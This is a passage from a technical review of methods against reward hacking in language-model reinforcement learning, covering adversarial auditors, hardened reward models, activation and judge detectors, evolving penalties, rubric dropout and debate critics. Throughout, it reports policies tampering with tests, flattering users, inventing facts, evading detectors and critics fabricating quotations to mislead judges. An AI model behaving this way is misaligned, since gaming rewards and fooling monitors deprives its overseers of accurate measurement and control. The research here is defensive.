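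Better judges prevented most of the harm in several of these experiments, but they do not make a score safe to optimise without limit. A judge can apply a rubric almost perfectly while the rubric rewards the wrong answers, and a policy with enough training can learn to persuade judges much stronger than itself. We don't know how far this holds for the largest models, because the trained policies here had between half a billion and 32 billion parameters. The wider literature has the same gap. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few used one with more than 32 billion parameters.

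## Updating the correction or the judging procedure during training

A policy trained on a corrected score adapts to the correction. If the developer then refits the correction on the policy's new answers and trains the policy again, the policy and the correction each change in response to the other. Two theories of how people respond to algorithms also describe this process.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) models classification as a game with two moves. First, a designer publishes a rule for classifying people, such as loan applicants. The applicants then change whatever the rule measures, which takes them some effort or money but doesn't make them better or worse borrowers. The designer should therefore choose the rule that will be most accurate after the applicants respond, which may differ from the most accurate rule on past data.

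Suppose that good answers contain three or more citations and bad ones contain two or fewer. A rule that accepts answers with at least three citations then classifies the audit data perfectly. But if acceptance earns 1 point and each added citation subtracts 0.4, adding up to two citations to gain acceptance still raises the score, so bad answers that started with one or two citations now pass. Raising the requirement to five makes the rule accurate again, because only answers that started with at least three can reach it with a net gain. However, good answers that started with three or four citations must now add unnecessary ones to pass.

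In policy training, the KL penalty discourages answers that the starting model rarely gives. Developers seldom know how easily a policy can produce each feature, so they can't work out the right scoring rule in advance. The practical alternative is to train a policy, label some of its answers and refit the rule.

### When repeated refitting settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied repeated refitting in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In terms of a correction, let $\theta$ be its coefficients, $D(\theta)$ the distribution of labelled answers from a policy trained with it, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ its error on a labelled answer $z$. A *stable point* is a correction that is already the best fit to the policy it produces:

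$$\theta_s = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_s)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Refitting at a stable point changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{L}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the most the answers can shift when $\theta$ changes by one unit, $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the error function, which must be positive, and $L$ limits how quickly the function's slope can change. Roughly, the policy's response has to be weak compared with how firmly the data determine the correction.

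In the earlier padding example, suppose the correction subtracts a fraction $c$ of the answer's length. The right value of $c$ is the share of the answer that is padding. Suppose also that a policy trained with correction $c$ ends up with a padding share of $0.9 - 0.4c$, because a larger correction reduces the reward for extra words.

The developer starts with $c = 0.5$, fitted on answers that are half padding. Training raises the padding share to 70%, so the developer refits $c$ to 0.7. The next policy writes 62% padding, the one after that 65%, and the process settles at about 64%. With a least-squares fit, $\gamma/L$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.4, so the condition $\varepsilon < \gamma/L$ holds. If the policy responded three times as strongly, each round would overshoot by more than the last.

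At the stable point the correction has a mean residual of zero, but the answers are 64% padding, compared with 50% before anyone trained against the judge. Stability means only that the correction fits the policy. Perdomo and colleagues also define an optimal point, where the correction's error is as small as possible once the policy's response is taken into account, but that error doesn't measure the quality of the answers either. For example, a policy that gave everyone the same padded reply would be very easy to score accurately.

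Language-model training may not meet the condition. If the developer refits a whole reward model, many settings of its weights fit the data equally well, so the error function is flat in some directions and $\gamma$ is zero. A correction with a few coefficients is more likely to meet it, provided its features vary separately in the data.

The policy can also respond very strongly. In the earlier example with normally distributed features, if the KL penalty strength were $\beta = 0.05$, raising a feature's weight by one unit would move its average by 20 units. The theory also assumes that each correction leads to one predictable distribution of answers, but the two unexploited biases in CHERRL suggest that chance affects which biases a policy discovers.

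The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so updating a correction can still work when the condition does not hold. Whether it works in those cases has to be tested by experiment.

### Rehearsing the exchange before training

A developer can run part of this exchange in advance, with another model standing in for the policy. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, do this in two stages. In the first, a language model called the Hacker searches for weaknesses in a frozen reward model. A small classifier called the Auditor reads the reward model's hidden state for each answer and estimates the probability $A$ that its high score is genuine. The Hacker's reward, apart from a KL penalty, is

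$$r(x,y) + \lambda \log A(x,y)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the value used in the experiments, an answer loses 0.05 points if the Auditor assigns it a 90% probability of being genuine, and 1.15 points if the Auditor assigns it 10%. The Hacker is therefore rewarded for answers that both score well and escape detection.

The Auditor's genuine examples are answers that people preferred in the original data, checked against a measure suited to the task. Its examples of exploitation come from the Hacker, but some of the Hacker's answers may be good, so a filter selects the suspicious ones:

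$$S = (1 - C)\,G$$

$G$ is the Hacker's answer's score minus the preferred answer's score, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. $C$ measures whether, in the reward model's hidden state, the Hacker's answer and the preferred answer differ from the rejected answer in the same direction. If the preferred answer scores 0.8, the rejected one 0.6 and the Hacker's 0.9, then $G$ is 0.5. With a $C$ of 0.2, the suspicion score is 0.4.

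During an initial period, the Hacker is updated five times for each Auditor update. After that, the Auditor is updated only when the Hacker is escaping detection. A store of up to 1,000 answers that the Auditor previously missed keeps it from forgetting old exploits.

In the second stage, a new policy trains on the reward model's score multiplied by $A^{\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ now sets the severity of the correction. With $\gamma = 2$, an answer with $A = 0.89$ keeps 79% of its score, and one with $A = 0.21$ keeps 4%. Those values of $A$ were the Auditor's average ratings for high-scoring genuine and exploitative answers, respectively, in one test. The genuine answers came from the same collection as the Auditor's training examples, so the test may overstate how well the Auditor separates the two kinds of answer. The method also needs positive scores, because multiplying a negative score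 by a number between 0 and 1 raises it.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. For the "Retrained reward model" column, Beigi and colleagues retrained the reward model once on the Hacker's answers, without an Auditor. ROUGE-L measures overlap with reference summaries. "Gaming" means passing visible programming tests without solving the problem.

| Measure | Starting model | Ordinary training | Retrained reward model | Auditor |
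|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| ROUGE-L | 22.8 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 25.0 |
| Gaming of programming tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Programs that pass held-out tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The Auditor prevented most of the exploitation with almost no loss of performance. Results were similar for two other models of about the same size. A correction can also help with biases it wasn't trained on. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy cut the average length from 347 tokens to 178, but reduced gaming of the programming tests only from 61% to 48%.

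The Auditor does not change while the final policy trains. Beigi and colleagues argue that it has already faced a Hacker trying to evade it, so ordinary training should test it less severely. They attribute its advantage over the retrained reward model to continuous checking, but both are fixed during the final training and score every answer. The advantage more likely comes from the separate classifier or from multiplying the score. The remaining 18.4% of gaming shows that a policy can still gain reward from answers that the frozen Auditor fails to catch.

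The experiments test the finished Auditor against policies optimised on it, which few tests of learned corrections have done. They do not include a new Hacker trained explicitly to get past the finished Auditor. The method also depends on outside information (human preferences and task measures) to confirm which answers are genuine. Training took about 72 hours on eight GPUs, and the developer needs access to the reward model's activations.

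### Hardening the reward model

A developer can instead train the reward model itself to resist manipulation. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, use a simple rule, that damaging an answer should never raise its score. They misspell or swap words, or insert an irrelevant sentence, to turn an answer $y$ into a damaged version $y'$. They then add a penalty to the reward model's training loss:

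$$w \cdot \max\big(0,\; r(x,y') - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

The penalty applies only when the damaged version of an answer scores higher than the original. This needs no new human labels, because the developer can assume that the damage didn't improve the answer. The method combines this penalty with training on small disturbances to the model's numerical representation of the text.

Researchers tested the hardened reward model by editing rejected answers, for up to 512 rounds, to make them outscore the preferred ones. Simple spelling and word changes succeeded 93% of the time against an ordinary reward model and 63% against the hardened one. Swapping in words that fit the context still succeeded against the hardened model 97% of the time. Inserting an irrelevant sentence raised a good answer's score in 2.33% of cases before hardening and 0.03% after. Training against one kind of damage often gave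 little protection from another, and developers who work from a list of known biases face the same difficulty.

Tamber and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B policies against the finished reward models. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the policy trained against the hardened reward model was chosen in 46.3% of comparisons and the policy trained against the ordinary one in 42.6%. With a stronger KL penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. The most heavily hardened reward model fitted held-out preferences worse than the ordinary one, but it also produced a better policy.

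These gains are small and come from one judge. The policies trained with hardened reward models also stayed closer to their starting point, which is consistent with less exploitation but doesn't establish it. Policies that exploit a reward model usually write fluent text, so resistance to misspellings and stray sentences covers only part of the problem. The original preference data is still the only source of information about what makes an answer good.

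### Detectors with a fixed design

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, give a better idea of how reliable a frozen detector is, because they repeated each experiment ten times. They trained Qwen3-4B in three environments with known loopholes. The policy could tamper with programming tests in one, agree with a patient's wrong diagnosis in another, and invent details for a biography in the third. The detector was either a classifier that read the policy's activations or a larger language model that read its answers.

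Penalising answers that a detector flags can teach a policy to evade the detector. In the programming environment, most runs still exploited the loophole when training only subtracted a penalty from the reward for flagged answers. The detectors' accuracy before training poorly predicted how well they worked during training. Artificial detectors with random errors and 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real detectors of equal or higher accuracy.

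Random errors give a policy no pattern to learn. With the 90% accurate artificial detector, exploiting the loophole had an expected reward of 0.8, while trying to solve the problem had one of about 1.25, and the policy could not change the detector's odds of making an error. This supports Gupta and Joshi's conclusion that the structure of a grader's errors matters more than their rate.

Wong and colleagues then flagged more answers, used a more capable judge and included easier problems. With the activation-based detector, they also discarded flagged answers instead of penalising them. In the medical environment, the improved detectors reduced agreement with wrong diagnoses by 22 to 23 percentage points, to about the level of a policy trained without the loophole. In the biography environment, the judge reduced exploitation by 86 points, but the activation-based detector reduced it by only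 9.

Using easier problems reduced exploitation even without a detector. In the programming environment, the policy exploited the loophole in every run on hard problems, but in 60% of runs on the easiest set. Lyu and colleagues found a similar effect with flaws in maths judges.

The policies in these experiments trained against the final detectors, so the experiments directly test whether a fixed detector survives optimisation. Some detectors survived, but many did not. The detectors relied on either labelled examples from related tasks or a much larger model, and setting the judge's threshold required some examples from the task itself. All the experiments used one small policy, and a real reward may have loopholes that nobody has thought to look for.

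### Penalties written during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, do update the correction while the policy trains. Their method, Dynalize, keeps a list of penalised behaviours and subtracts half a point for each one that an answer shows:

$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5 \sum_{j \in \mathcal{B}_t} h_j(x,y)$$

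$\mathcal{B}_t$ is the list at training step $t$, and $h_j$ is 1 if a judge finds behaviour $j$ in the answer and 0 if not.

Every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reviews 32 recent answers, two to each of 16 prompts. It is given their scores and told which ones training is reinforcing, and it looks for undesirable habits in the reinforced answers. It can propose a penalty only if the habit appears in answers to at least two prompts. A second check discards proposals that duplicate an existing penalty, and each review adds at most one penalty to the list. A penalty is removed when the policy stops triggering it. Training continues during each review. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, checks every answer against the current list.

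The experiments covered mental health counselling and short stories, using a policy with 35 billion parameters. The counselling reward model was trained on psychologists' preferences, and the story reward model on readers' preferences. External benchmarks, graded by language models, served as a proxy for the true reward.

| Training | Counselling, best (1–6) | Counselling, end | Stories, best (0–100) | Stories, end |
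|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the peak and reduced, but didn't eliminate, the decline after it. Without them, about 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The method found 20 bad habits in counselling, including asking several questions at once and lecturing users on psychology. By the end of training, the average reply showed more than four of these habits without the penalties and fewer than two with them.

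GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and also graded the benchmarks, so it might have favoured policies that avoided what it had penalised. Baldo and colleagues had two other models grade the counselling conversations again. Averaged over the last part of training, the advantage was 0.46 and 0.64 points with these graders, compared with 0.45 with GLM 5.2. The largest gain was on a scale that measures repetitive, formulaic language, which is close to what the penalties target. The other four scales improved by 0.19 to 0.35 points. The counselling comparison used only one run of each kind, and no psychologist graded the results.

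Their next experiment is especially relevant to fixed corrections. They used the discovered habits to build about 15,000 new preference pairs, each with a high-scoring answer that triggered no penalties and another that triggered at least one. They added these pairs to the original 30,000, retrained the reward model and trained a new policy against it. The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. The new policy's bad habits were mostly different from the old ones.

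The retrained reward model was about as accurate on test data as the original (78.6% against 78.5%), so its accuracy did not indicate whether the correction would last. The experiment is a fair test of correcting known biases once, using examples from a policy that had already exploited them. The correction didn't last, although adding evolving penalties to the retrained model again gave better results than using that model alone.

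Evolving penalties leave no final version to test in the same way, because the list at the end of training fits the habits of one policy, and a new policy trained against that fixed list might well develop others. The method also adds a penalty only after a habit has appeared in several answers. It depends on a capable outside model to identify undesirable habits, so a flaw that this model shares with the reward model would go unpenalised. The main extra work is an additional check of every answer, about 102,000 checks over 200 training steps, but the developer doesn't have to restart training.

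### Scoring a random part of the rubric

Developers can also change how the judge's verdicts become a reward. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, randomly leave out 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria at each training step. The reward is then a weighted average of the judge's verdicts on the criteria that remain:

$$\tilde r_t(x,y) = \sum_{k \in K_t} \frac{w_k}{W_t}\; s(c_k, x, y)$$

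Here $K_t$ is the set of remaining criteria at step $t$, $W_t$ is their total weight, and the other symbols are the same as in the earlier rubric formula. Each step uses the same criteria for all 16 answers to a prompt, so their scores are comparable. The judge still checks the whole rubric, so the method needs no extra judging.

Suppose two answers each beat their group's average by 4 points, one on a single criterion and the other by a point on each of four criteria. If dropout gives each criterion a 50% chance of being left out, both answers keep an average lead of 2 points, but the standard deviation of the lead is 2 points for the first answer and 1 point for the second. Dropout makes the reward for exploiting a single criterion less reliable without making it smaller on average. That should slow exploitation, but the incentive remains. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as an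 intuition and not as a proven result.

Qwen3 policies were trained on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gold judge, graded answers to separate benchmark questions. The table shows average gold scores late in training, from steps 400 to 600.

| Policy size (parameters) | Medical: full rubric, 30% dropped, 50% dropped | Science: full rubric, 30% dropped, 50% dropped |
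|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2, 29.2, 30.1 | 50.4, 56.8, 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2, 23.9, 26.2 | 41.6, 47.0, 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3, 18.0, 16.3 | 34.4, 36.8, 37.8 |

Dropout helped in 11 of the 12 comparisons and made no difference in the other. It had little effect on the best score during training and mainly reduced the later decline. On science questions, the largest policy's gold score fell from its peak by 21.5 points with the full rubric and by 16.4 points with 50% dropout. The advantage lasted through a second pass over the prompts. In the medical experiment, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower score than using them all.

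Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words. If two criteria reward the same thing, dropping each independently with a 50% chance removes both only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also grouped similar criteria and dropped them together, which improved the gold score further in both subjects and at every policy size.

The policies trained under the full procedure, so these results already include whatever they learned to exploit in it. But each condition had only one run, and the gold scores still fell after their peak. Dropout can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks, so it is unlikely to fix the omissions that Mahmoud and colleagues found, such as too little weight on avoiding false claims. Most of the judge's errors also remained. With 50% dropout, the training judge wrongly credited 37.2% of medical criteria on the benchmark, compared with 40.4% without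 it.

### A critic that learns with the policy

In debate training, the policy's opponent learns at the same time as the policy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a language model's verdicts supply the reward.) The model writes a solution as the solver and argues that the solution is wrong as the critic. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct.

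The judge gives eight verdicts on each solution. If six favour the solver, the solver gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The judge stays frozen throughout training. Known answers are used only to measure the results.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers as the reward | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on known answers. More importantly, it kept accuracy near its peak and preserved the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer. When the judge was used alone, that ability steadily declined, and accuracy fell after its peak while the reward kept rising. The critic is therefore especially useful when a developer has no answer key to show when to stop training.

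The critic also has to learn during training, since a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone in preliminary experiments. Kenton and colleagues also compared solvers and critics from slightly earlier and later points in training. Both improved at first, then levelled off after about 40% of the steps, with no clear sign of cycling. They seem to have reached a stable point, although the comparison covered only neighbouring stages of one run.

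Debate introduced its own length bias. Without a word limit, critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, so debate in effect worked only with a manually set length correction applied to the critic. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will probably exploit the judge by default without such restrictions, but they acknowledge that a short limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

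The critic didn't become honest either, because its reward depended on the solver losing. It learned to attack correct solutions even though some versions of its instructions told it to confirm them. Its valid criticisms pointed out skipped steps, while its weaker ones quibbled over the wording of the problem. When the judge was deliberately weakened, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply in that setting raised accuracy close to that of the ordinary judge with a critic. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used known answers to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, but the critic improved only slowly.

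Debate is slower than training with the judge alone. It used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. It needs no human labels during training, but the frozen judge must recognise a good criticism. The word limit and other settings would also be harder to tune on tasks without known answers, which are needed to check whether accuracy has improved.

The solver trained against the critic and the frozen judge throughout, so the experiment tested debate under real optimisation, but it didn't test how a new solver would fare against the finished critic. Kenton and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026), also on maths, that had a different result. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with false criticisms. Persuasive but wrong criticism would probably be harder to spot on questions of advice or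 style, where the judge has no single correct answer to check the arguments against.
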